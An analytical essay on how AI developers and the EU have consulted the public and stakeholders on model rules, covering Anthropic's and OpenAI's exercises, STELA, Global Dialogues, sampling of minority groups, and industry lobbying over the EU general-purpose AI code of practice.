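Seeing actual answers was an improvement on voting for abstract principles, and would probably have exposed the problem with "least scary" at once. But OpenAI inferred rules from its participants' choices and acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with them, and that only asking them again would establish what they meant. A better design would show people a draft rule and answers from a model that follows it, including awkward cases, and let them revise the rule.

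### Where staff made the choices

| Decision | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Americans who followed news about AI | People in 19 countries who could read English |
| What they saw first | 21 seed statements | Selected prompts with four answers each |
| What counted as a finding | Statements that passed moderation and reached a Polis score | Large gaps between people and the ranker |
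| How it became a rule | Staff merged and reworded statements | A model or a researcher drafted changes |
| Who had the last word | The cut-off score | Internal reviewers |

In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, staff shaped the text at many points, but unlike OpenAI's reviewers, they could not reject a rule that scored well enough just because they disliked it. Anthropic probably found it easier to be bound by the public because it was training a research model that would not reach its customers, whereas OpenAI was editing the rules for its products.

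OpenAI's review also gives the public the most influence over the least binding rules. The company says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority, so public input mainly affects defaults that users can already override. Those defaults still matter because many people never change them. But a majority that wanted to change a hard limit would be much less likely to succeed.

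In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) help explain why companies choose designs like these. They interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of them from AI companies, about involving the public in AI development. Interviewees described participation as expensive, and often nobody in the company was clearly responsible for it. Asking 1,000 people for some 40 votes each keeps the cost down, as does letting a model draft the proposals.

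Interviewees also found it hard to consult the public about general-purpose systems, because people cannot easily judge a technology without knowing who will use it and for what. One had run a broad discussion about AI models, but the company did not find it useful. The vaguer principles in the Public constitution suggest a similar difficulty. OpenAI's specific prompts reduced this difficulty but let the company decide which situations people judged.

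Some interviewees worried about exploiting participants or using them for publicity. One, at a large company, recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Nothing suggests this happened at Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI had no need to ask participants again because its reviewers could set a proposal aside.

Interviewees thought that companies had little incentive to publish what they learned from participation. Anthropic and OpenAI did better than this suggests, because both released their participants' responses. The interviews took place before either exercise and covered a small sample of people, most of whom already had an interest in participation.

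### What became of the public's rules

The strongest argument for both exercises is that the public's answers went into a document. Outsiders can trace a statement from the Polis votes to the principle it was merged into, and then look for its effect on the model. They can't do that with Meta's forums, because the company reports only that the findings informed its strategy.

At least one of the 2023 principles was used in a released product as well as in the experimental model. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from the collective exercise to Claude's constitution. The exercise consulted the general public, and people with disabilities, the community this principle affects, had no special role in proposing it, wording it or choosing it from the 75. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with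 a long document that explains its reasoning, so any remaining influence of the 2023 votes is hard to trace.

OpenAI had used public input before the August 2025 study. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It said that early insights had "directly informed some modifications", but that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

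OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change to the document, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group drawn from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one of the usual reasons for an update, along with problems found internally, changes in safety policy and new products. This feedback includes online forms, published criticism and organised studies. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes, but doesn't name one that came from the collective alignment study.

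The Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to reach within about three months. This keeps it realistic, but also means the public mostly comments on plans the company has already made. OpenAI publishes the Spec's source text, so anyone can compare two versions and see what changed. The company could add a note to each change that came from a public study, giving the share of participants who supported it and any differences between what they asked for and what OpenAI wrote.

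## Asking groups that general samples under-represent

Anthropic and OpenAI each consulted about 1,000 people, but even samples of that size include few members of a small community. Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents had a sample of 503, which would include about ten people from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If half of those ten supported a proposal, the group's nominal margin of error would be 31 percentage points, using the same calculation as for the Colorado poll.

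The group's true support could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so the organiser has learned almost nothing about it. The group also barely affects the total. If 60% of everyone else supports the proposal and all ten members oppose it, overall support is still 59%. The total would be the same even if the ten would lose their jobs and the proposal would make little difference to the majority.

Large surveys can have the same problem. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes British health surveys that claimed to be nationally representative. One put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%, although the surveys showed no such discrepancy for the majority.

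### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is oversampling: recruiting a small group in a higher proportion than its share of the population, then giving each member's answers less weight in the total. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) suggests giving each group places in proportion to the square root of its population share. For groups of 2% and 98%, the square roots are in the ratio 1 to 7, so the smaller group gets one place in eight.

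| Sample of 503 | In proportion | Square root | Half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the 2% group | 10 | 63 | about 252 |
| Margin of error for the group | 31 points | 12 points | 6 points |
| Effective sample for the total | 503 | 457 | 262 |
| Margin of error for the total | 4.4 points | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |

The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would give equally precise results. It equals the actual sample size divided by the sum of q²/p over the groups, where q is a group's share of the population and p is its share of the sample. If 63 of the 503 people in a sample belong to a group that makes up 2% of the population, the sum is 0.02²/0.125 + 0.98²/0.875 = 1.10, and the effective sample size is 503/1.10, or 457.

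The total therefore loses very little precision. Recruitment costs more, because an organiser who contacts people at random has to approach about 3,150 to find 63 members, even if everyone agrees to take part. After weighting, the group again counts for 2% of the total, so the majority can still outvote it. Oversampling shows the organiser that the group objects, but the organiser still has to decide whether that matters.

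Separate sessions let members of a group talk without explaining their background to others, and without the unequal speaking time that can occur in mixed groups. However, nobody else hears their reasons, and someone must later reconcile what the different groups said. Reserved seats address this by putting more members of the group on a mixed panel, for example six out of 60 instead of one. The six can persuade the other panelists, but they can still lose the vote, and they may feel obliged to speak for their whole group.

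A right to object gives the group actual power, since the organiser has to change or drop a proposal that the group rejects. It also lets a few people block something that would benefit many others, and somebody has to decide who may exercise it. (Polis's scoring gives opinion minorities a weaker protection, which does not help a group whose members are spread across larger clusters.)

### STELA

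Between December 2022 and March 2023, Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, held separate online discussions with four communities in the US. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes two 90-minute sessions with each community, involving 44 Americans in total: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian people, 11 African Americans and nine Latino people. The arithmetic problem described above does not apply to women, who make up about half of a general sample. The researchers chose the four communities partly for their history of marginalisation in the US and partly because recruitment was feasible.

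To prepare the sessions, experts on harmful speech listed themes for each community, such as stereotypes about immigration status. The researchers then had one chatbot provoke another into producing questionable answers on these themes. They picked six to ten of the hundreds of conversations for each session, choosing ones that seemed neither harmless nor badly toxic so that participants would discuss where the boundary lay.

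Before the discussion, participants rated the conversations on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. They then discussed each one with a moderator and rated it again in private. In each community's first session, the moderator asked which themes were missing, and the researchers added those to the material for the second session.

Two researchers turned the participants' comments into rules. For example, when a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules from different sessions and kept any rule that only one researcher had noted, which left 38 rules. Outside experts then checked the rules against the participants' statements.

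In STELA, a single person's comment could apparently become a rule, whereas a statement in Anthropic's 2023 exercise needed about 85% agreement in both opinion groups. STELA's approach is better at preserving a concern that few people share, but its final list doesn't show how many participants agreed with each rule.

#### How the rules differed from developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues sorted their rules into ten categories, along with the rules that developers had written for three models from 2022 and 2023. A rule could belong to more than one category. The table shows five of the categories and each one's share of the total.

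| | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Developers wrote mostly about preventing harm, while participants wanted balanced answers that gave sources and made no assumptions about the user. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose experiences others often dismiss may be particularly sensitive to a chatbot that also dismisses them.

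That may be right, but the study can't show it, because no group from the majority went through the same process. The general public in Anthropic's exercise also emphasized objectivity more than Anthropic had, so part of the difference may be between developers and everyone else. The choice of conversations must also explain some of the difference, because the researchers had removed the most toxic examples to spare participants, who then had less reason to ask for rules against threats or weapons.

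The comments that drew on a community's own experience are stronger evidence for the method. A chatbot had attributed the lack of internet access among African Americans to socio-economic factors. One participant called this partly correct, but said it left out that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools". Latino participants wanted chatbots to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want them to infer race from skin colour. A vote on short statements would probably not have produced the point about schools, because someone had to see the inadequate answer first.

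#### Nine people speaking for millions

Small groups are better for discovering concerns than for measuring how common they are. If 20% of a community holds a view, the chance that at least one of nine randomly chosen members holds it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. For a view held by 5%, the chance is only 37%. If three of the nine raise a concern, the share of the community that has it could be anywhere from well under 10% to over half.

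The two groups discussed different conversations, which also limits comparisons between the communities. Eight of the 30 category labels for the Southeast Asian group's rules were "helpful", against two of 21 for the women's group, but this difference may reflect the conversations they discussed. The sample was also not random. All participants spoke fluent English, which left out many recent immigrants, and "Southeast Asian" covers people with little in common beyond a region of origin.

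Bergman and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe the process as neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. Participants did not have to agree on anything, did not use the chatbot and did not propose the rules. The researchers left open how to train a model on the rules, and whether those rules would reduce harm more than a developer's own. They also found that some of the participants' preferences were in tension with experts' views on law and human rights, and think the experts should sometimes prevail. That is reasonable when a rule would harm a third party, but it gives the experts more power than the community.

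### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the 2023 exercise, tries to reach people whom American samples leave out entirely. Its Global Dialogues survey about 1,000 people per round, in 50 to 70 countries. The project launched them publicly in February 2025 and planned a round every two months that year. By 2026 it had completed at least seven, according to its *CIP Research Fellowship*.

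Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research, recruits the participants and describes its method in a case study it published, *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025). The company allocates places to each region of the world in proportion to its population, so if 8.5% of people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the places go there. It also balances the sample by sex and country where it has many members. In regions where people are harder to reach, anyone can take a place until the quota is full, which could leave some countries with very few participants. Participants then spend about half an hour answering open questions and voting on each other's answers on Remesh, a platform that translates between seven languages.

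Hadfield, who works for the project, measured how closely the first seven rounds matched the world's population:

score = 1 − ½ × the sum of |share of sample − share of population| over all groups

A score of 0.6 means that 40% of the sample would have to be in different groups for a perfect match. The averages were:

| Groups compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| Country | 0.60 |
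| Country and urban or rural area | 0.42 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 |

Hadfield's scale classes any score below 0.4 as poor. The last score could not reach 1, because there are 2,699 such groups and even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would get only 0.79. The World Values Survey, an academic survey of some 57,600 people per round, scores lower, at 0.20, because it covers fewer countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) calls the dialogues the world's "most representative signal" of what people want from AI. The comparison gives that claim some support, but the most representative survey available may still represent many people badly.

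Weighting can correct some of the mismatch, but it loses much more precision here than in the oversampling example because it has to magnify the answers of a few people. After weighting by country, gender and age, about 1,000 responses give an effective sample of 189 on average, and the margin of error rises from 3 points to 7. Weighting by country and urban or rural area leaves an effective sample of about 96 and a margin of 10 points. Weighting can't correct for groups with no respondents. Hadfield also points out that a well-matched sample can mislead if the people in each group are unlike the rest of that group, and a villager who answers surveys on Prolific may well be unlike the rest of the village.

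#### The round on AI agents

The sixth round, in 2025, covered AI agents, and its findings fed into the Industry-Wide Forum. About eight in ten participants preferred agents that ask for permission in high-stakes matters, even if that makes them slower. Among those who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake.

The Collective Intelligence Project also reports that a majority of participants used AI daily, including 53% of urban residents and 38% of rural residents. If these figures all measure the same thing, a majority is possible only if more than 80% of participants lived in urban areas (0.8 × 53 + 0.2 × 38 = 50). If 55% did, which was the UN's estimate for the world in 2018, the same rates would give 46%. The reported majority may therefore be a result of having too few rural residents in the sample.

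The project also needs to check some of its headline figures. According to its post on agents, 38% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, and this share was steady across rounds. Agnew, the project's research director, gives 37%, but the annual review gives 58%. The review also reports over 10,000 participants in six rounds, while Hadfield counts about 7,500 in seven.

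#### Who is still missing

Online recruitment excludes people without internet access, and seven languages are a small fraction of the world's roughly seven thousand. *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)* (Mor, 2025) describes how speakers of "digitally marginalized languages" have little or no access to the benefits of digital technology. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* estimates that AI poorly represents the native languages and local conditions of 4 billion people, and mentions mistranslated medical and agricultural advice. A farmer who loses a crop because of such advice has a strong interest in how developers test their models, but is unlikely to take part in a survey on Remesh.

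Telephone surveys can reach some of these people. The UN's development agency (UNDP) had a polling company interview about 1,000 people per country, mainly by phone (*2025 AI Survey Methodology*, 2025). But Lau and Nugroho (2026), in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, note that a question people easily understand in one country may confuse people in another. Surveys also have to explain more as they reach more people who have never used AI. These people may still be affected by it, for example when a bank's model rejects their loan, and they need to know about that use of AI before they can have an informed preference about it. A half-hour session leaves little time to explain this.

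The Collective Intelligence Project's Samiksha programme in India avoids part of this difficulty by asking people to judge specific answers. The project runs it with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays workers for small digital tasks. Workers write and evaluate questions on health, farming, education and law in their own languages. The project reports more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 evaluations. Workers can recognise a chatbot's bad advice about a local crop without having an opinion on AI in general, and they are paid to point it out. However, Samiksha mainly tests how well models perform, which is only one of the things people might want a say in.

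### Taking knowledge without sharing power

Reaching more people does not give them more influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which talk of participation hides an exploitative relationship. They argue that the public already works for AI companies, often unpaid and without knowing it, for example by classifying photos to prove that they are human. A consultation can add to this work if the community explains what offends or harms its members and the developer gets a better product, but the community has no say in how the developer uses it.

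They also see a conflict between participation and growth. A company may consult one community early on, but it makes money by selling the product in many other places without paying for a new consultation in each. As the product spreads, the early consultation becomes less relevant to the people who use it.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) cites British colonial rule in 1920s Africa as a warning. The British governed through local chiefs, which made their rule look legitimate while they kept the power. The paper also argues that participation organised by private companies can't replace democratic politics, because citizens have rights against a government that participants don't have against a company. Three of the researchers later worked on STELA, so the STELA team knew these objections well, and STELA also warns that participation can be extractive.

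Even a project that a community runs itself can benefit others. Masakhane, an online community for research on African languages, involved more than 400 people from over 20 countries in a machine translation project. Participants chose their own roles, voted on meeting agendas, and created benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages. But companies can use such openly shared work in their own products, and Birhane and colleagues fear that companies will benefit more than the speakers do because they have the computing power to exploit it.

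Communities also rarely control the questions they are asked. Of the 44 published surveys about AI that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* reports that companies, governments and other partners can submit questions for the dialogues. Participants can raise other points in their open answers, but only within a topic that someone else has chosen.

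#### Burden and payment

Small groups also do more of the work. Under the square-root rule in the first table, each member of the 2% group is seven times as likely to be asked as anyone else. Birhane and colleagues describe an "epistemic burden", the effort of learning enough to question and decide. If ten developers each hold sessions with the same community, its members may have to explain the same stereotypes ten times. Developers could reduce this repetition by publishing what they learn, as Google DeepMind did with STELA's rules, and by reading one another's results before recruiting.

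Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who take part. STELA paid its 44 participants $75 an hour, or $150 each and $6,600 in total. This is decent pay and a trivial sum for Google, so cost is a poor excuse for not paying. But a fee only compensates people for their time and doesn't give them any say over what happens to the rules they helped to write.

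### When a community can refuse

In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, te reo Māori, in ten days. This was enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The community refused to share the recordings with companies, arguing that outsiders with no connection to the language would otherwise shape its future. It drew up data sovereignty protocols and insisted that Māori people must build any technology that uses the data and must benefit directly from it.

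The refusal had force because the community had something that companies could not easily get elsewhere. The participants in STELA had no such leverage. If they had stayed at home, Google DeepMind could still have written rules for its chatbots, probably with less attention to impartiality. The best argument against rejecting consultations to avoid lending them legitimacy is that a community that stays away is still affected, and its objections may never reach the people who decide. Despite their criticism, Birhane and colleagues want participation to grow, partly because projects fail when they lack the knowledge of the people they affect. They also count deliberate refusal as a form of participation. But unless a community publishes its reasons for refusing, a developer can easily mistake its silence for lack of interest.

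In 2025, members of r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, learned that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there to test how persuasive they were. The moderators protested and the researchers decided not to publish their results, but members had already been experimented on without knowing it. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as an example of the harm done when researchers disregard a community's values. Since many online communities already have rules and ways of settling disputes, the paper proposes that they become partners in developing and testing models. Wikipedia's editors, for example, have long helped build and check the models that rate the quality of edits.

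Even when a community controls a decision, somebody has to speak for it, and some members may have more say than others. Birhane and colleagues note that the people left out of participation are typically the worst off, such as those with low literacy or little free time, and that the word "community" can hide differences in power. A council with a veto may mainly represent the community's best-connected members. It would have a better claim to the veto if ordinary members could vote down its decisions.

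Developers can give up some control before they have a perfect council. A written agreement before the first session could settle who owns the recordings and which later uses need the participants' consent. STELA's participants gave informed consent to take part, but Bergman and colleagues say the participants did not have full control over what the study produced.

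## The drafting of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

In most of the consultations so far, the sponsor could ignore the result. The consultation on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, however, settled duties for developers, such as when outsiders must test a model before its release. About 1,000 participants from companies, campaign groups, universities and public bodies commented on drafts, and 13 independent experts decided what to write. The process involved no lottery or opinion survey.

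The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning companies that develop models able to do many kinds of task and put them on the market. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explains that the code spells out how to carry out those duties. Every provider needs a policy for complying with copyright law, and nearly all must document their models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which could harm society on a large scale. The act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the act, but any that refuse to follow it must demonstrate this in some other way.

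### Who could take part

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) let academics and other experts join from anywhere if they could prove relevant expertise. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Campaign groups and rightsholders' organisations had to be present in the EU, show a legitimate interest and represent a wider group. A translator whose books had gone into a training dataset could therefore not join simply because the decision affected her, and had to find an association to represent her or qualify as an expert.

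Participants were unpaid, which matters more to a charity than to a company with its own policy department. They joined one or more of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, appointed the chairs and vice-chairs. It required them to declare their interests and to have none that could affect their independence. The chairs, who were also unpaid, included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

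The chairs had a lot of discretion. Their instructions were to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly, and participants never voted on the text.

### Three drafts and a final text

| | Published | Time for written comments | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | July 30, 2024 | Until September | 427 |
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
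| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | 27 days, including Christmas | 336 |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | 19 days | |
| Final code | July 10, 2025 | None | |

The submission counts come from the chairs' statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. After each draft, the working groups met online, the chairs held a separate workshop for model providers, and participants heard a summary at a plenary.

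The timetable was tight. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), written comments on that draft were due by January 15, but the working group on governance met on January 16 and the one on copyright on January 17, so participants could not use what they heard at those meetings in their written comments.

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs admitted that they were short of time and warned that some passages may be unchanged only because nobody had got to them yet. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the schedule "insane" in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but thought that the drafts were becoming more specific and coherent, which suggested that the feedback was working reasonably well. He was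 writing before the third draft, which contained the change that critics objected to most.

Comments on the third draft closed on March 30, and the Commission published the final code more than three months later without another round of comments. Some companies may have seen more than the plenary did. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) reported in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. But according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*, Meta, Google and OpenAI told the press the day after publication that they still had to study the code, though this may just have been a polite way to postpone an answer.

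### The charge of capture

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence on politics, published an investigation of the drafting. They interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and obtained confidential lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* claims that large technology companies had structural advantages from early on and used them to weaken the code.

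Providers' main advantage was the separate workshops, where they could talk to the chairs directly. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, and about 350 other organisations had no access. Google had complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. This was true by headcount, but companies that could meet the drafters separately had little need for more seats in the plenary.

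In the ordinary meetings, participants submitted written questions beforehand and voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Ranking questions by votes favours large groups, as a simple majority would have done on Polis. The investigators' sources said participants could not unmute themselves. According to the Commission's account of the November meetings, participants could give verbal feedback and question the chairs. Both accounts may be accurate, because participants could apply for speaking slots, though they sometimes had to apply before seeing the document under discussion.

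Rightsholders had trouble finding each other. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. Her organisation complained to the Commission that the procedure was rushed. The German book trade association Börsenverein (2025) argued that the third draft settled open questions of copyright law to authors' disadvantage.

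Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said that civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. Providers had attended several workshops by then.

The investigation also looked at the three consultancies that supported the AI Office. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells services built on several US providers' models. The think tank CEPS's paying members include Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to insiders, the consultancies collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments, so they could have filtered what the chairs read. However, nobody has produced an example of a slanted summary, and a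 professor of public management consulted for the investigation said that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

#### Why the chairs met providers separately

The Commission did not answer the investigators before they published, and Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the groups were still complaining of its silence in June. Its reasons for the workshops therefore have to come from the drafting documents, which contain two. First, the AI Office wrote that providers are the code's "main addressees", since they can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Second, the chairs wrote that providers' expertise and experience helped inform the second draft.

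The argument from addressees is the weaker one. It justifies asking companies whether a rule is workable, but the rule also affects the people it is meant to protect, and they got no such workshops. The argument from knowledge is harder to dismiss, because even very good academics may not know how a company trains and tests its models. For example, the third draft asked developers to report on a model's likely risks and planned safeguards four weeks after notifying the AI Office of it. Microsoft objected in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that in most cases this would be before training had finished and before the tests that reveal what the model can do. The chairs needed to know that, but the information came from a company that wanted to avoid the report, and outsiders could dispute it only after hearing it.

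The AI Office promised in its call to make the minutes of the workshops available to all plenary participants, and the Commission repeated in December 2024 that it would share them. The investigators' sources said that it had not done so. If they are right, academics and campaigners could not check what providers told the chairs. The Commission could have prevented this quite easily, for example by removing trade secrets from the minutes before circulating them.

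### Which risks developers must assess

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models
- automated AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

The second draft separated systemic risks from "additional risks" that developers would only need to consider. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination to this optional group. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft had asked EU governments for this change, in identical wording, after the second draft.

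Many participants and politicians protested. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes a letter in which seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". CAIDP, a campaign group that belonged to three of the working groups, made the same complaint. Microsoft, by contrast, wanted to make assessing harmful manipulation optional too, arguing that the risk depends on how a product uses the model and that the AI Act already bans manipulative techniques.

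Microsoft did not get this. The final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires signatories to assess four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible risks, based on five broad types that include risks to fundamental rights, and assess the ones they identify as systemic. This is stronger than the third draft, where such risks were only for "potential consideration". But the developer still decides whether discrimination by its model is serious enough to count as a systemic risk, as van der Geest had feared when she read the third draft.

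The chairs may have had a legal reason for the change. Corporate Europe Observatory criticises the third draft for covering discrimination only if it is reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". Both conditions echo the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, as the AI Office summarised it in July 2024. Simple software can discriminate against job applicants, so it is reasonable to argue that discrimination is not specific to the most capable models. However, the definition was the same in November 2024, when the chairs put discrimination on the list, so although the law allowed them to remove it, the law does not explain why they changed their minds.

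### Outside evaluation of models

The first draft would have required "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators, and independent testing afterwards where appropriate. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) opposed giving evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to models on request. In its paper on the third draft, Microsoft asked for outside assessment to become optional, arguing that the act allows internal or external testing, that there are few qualified assessors and that there is no agreed way to judge them. The company wrote that the code should encourage outside assessment before release only when a model poses additional risks compared with existing models, the developer lacks the expertise to assess those risks, and qualified assessors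 are available.

The final code still requires developers to have outside evaluators assess a model before release, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been assessed, or if the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluators. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

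These exceptions resemble two of Microsoft's three conditions, but they may not be a partial success for the company, because the chairs had raised both points in the first draft, five months before Microsoft's paper. The chairs asked when outside assessment would be unnecessary and how to allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry, and they wrote that models resembling ones already in safe use need less thorough measures. Industry still had some influence on the first draft, which also drew on a workshop with providers in October 2024. Without the minutes, it is impossible to tell who first suggested either exception.

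### What a granted request proves

| Request | Who asked | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Take discrimination off the mandatory list | Google, Microsoft | Granted, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| Take harmful manipulation off the list | Microsoft | Refused |
| Make outside evaluation optional | Microsoft | Refused, with two exceptions to the duty |
| Make assessing risks to fundamental rights mandatory again | Campaign groups, members of parliament | Partly granted |

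A match between a company's request and the final text is weak evidence of capture, because independent drafters also grant some requests. Suppose that captured drafters would grant 90% of a company's requests and independent ones 45%, and that an observer initially thinks each possibility equally likely. After one granted request, the probability of capture is:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45) = 67%

If the company also made a second request and the drafters refused it, the probability falls to:

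(0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.55) = 27%

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a list of a lobby's successes means little without a list of its failures. The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that all requests are independent and equally important, while a company may accept losing two minor points to win the one it cares about. Capture can also affect only one chapter. Apart from discrimination, Corporate Europe Observatory's strongest examples concern copyright, where the third draft replaced a duty to check other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information.

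Industry didn't get everything it wanted. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve industry associations found the third draft "encouraging" but insufficient. After publication, the co-chairs of the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act endorsed the final code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*.

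There is strong evidence that providers had better access than anyone else, but the evidence that they controlled the text is much weaker. The change on discrimination is the most plausible example of lobbying altering a provision, and the most useful thing the Commission could publish is the chairs' reasons for that change.

### Channels of influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the AI industry might capture policy in the US. The experts most often mentioned six channels. Companies can influence which problems officials take up and how they see them (agenda-setting), lobby officials (advocacy), and control what information officials get (information management). They can also influence the academics and journalists officials rely on, or benefit from officials' respect for their status.

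| Channel | Experts who mentioned it | Evidence from the drafting of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies presented the drafts as a threat to innovation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Workshops, private meetings and papers sent to governments |
| Academic capture | 10 | Technology companies among the members of CEPS |
| Information management | 9 | Minutes of the workshops apparently not shared |
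| Cultural capture through status | 7 | None directly |
| Media capture | 7 | None reported |

The numbers show how many experts thought of each channel, but not how well it works. Brussels also differs from Washington. Still, the list helps separate the parts of the charge that are supported by evidence from those that aren't.

Advocacy is the easiest to document, because German law makes companies register the papers they send to the federal government. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) shows that Microsoft sent its paper on the third draft to the economy ministry on April 8, nine days after the deadline for written comments. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists six papers from Google, totaling 130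 pages. National governments were worth lobbying because their representatives sit on the AI Board, which assessed the finished code. Euronews (2025) reports that the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

Agenda-setting by companies is harder to establish. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the code, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". Her promise could be a response to their criticism, but the Commission had already made competitiveness and lighter regulation its priorities, so the companies may have been appealing to an existing agenda.

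CEPS's membership is weak evidence of academic capture. CEPS helped to organise the process but did not write the code, and the rules barred anyone with a compromising financial interest from becoming a chair.

The companies' strongest source of influence was their ability to refuse to sign, which fits none of the six channels very well. The code was voluntary and would have been nearly pointless without the largest developers. Meta's chief lobbyist said publicly that the company would not sign without significant changes. One civil-society representative thought the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Māori speakers were in a similarly strong position when they withheld their recordings, but the campaign groups were not. Reporters Without Borders walked out, and the drafting went on without it. Others stayed because they feared the code would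 become even weaker if they left.

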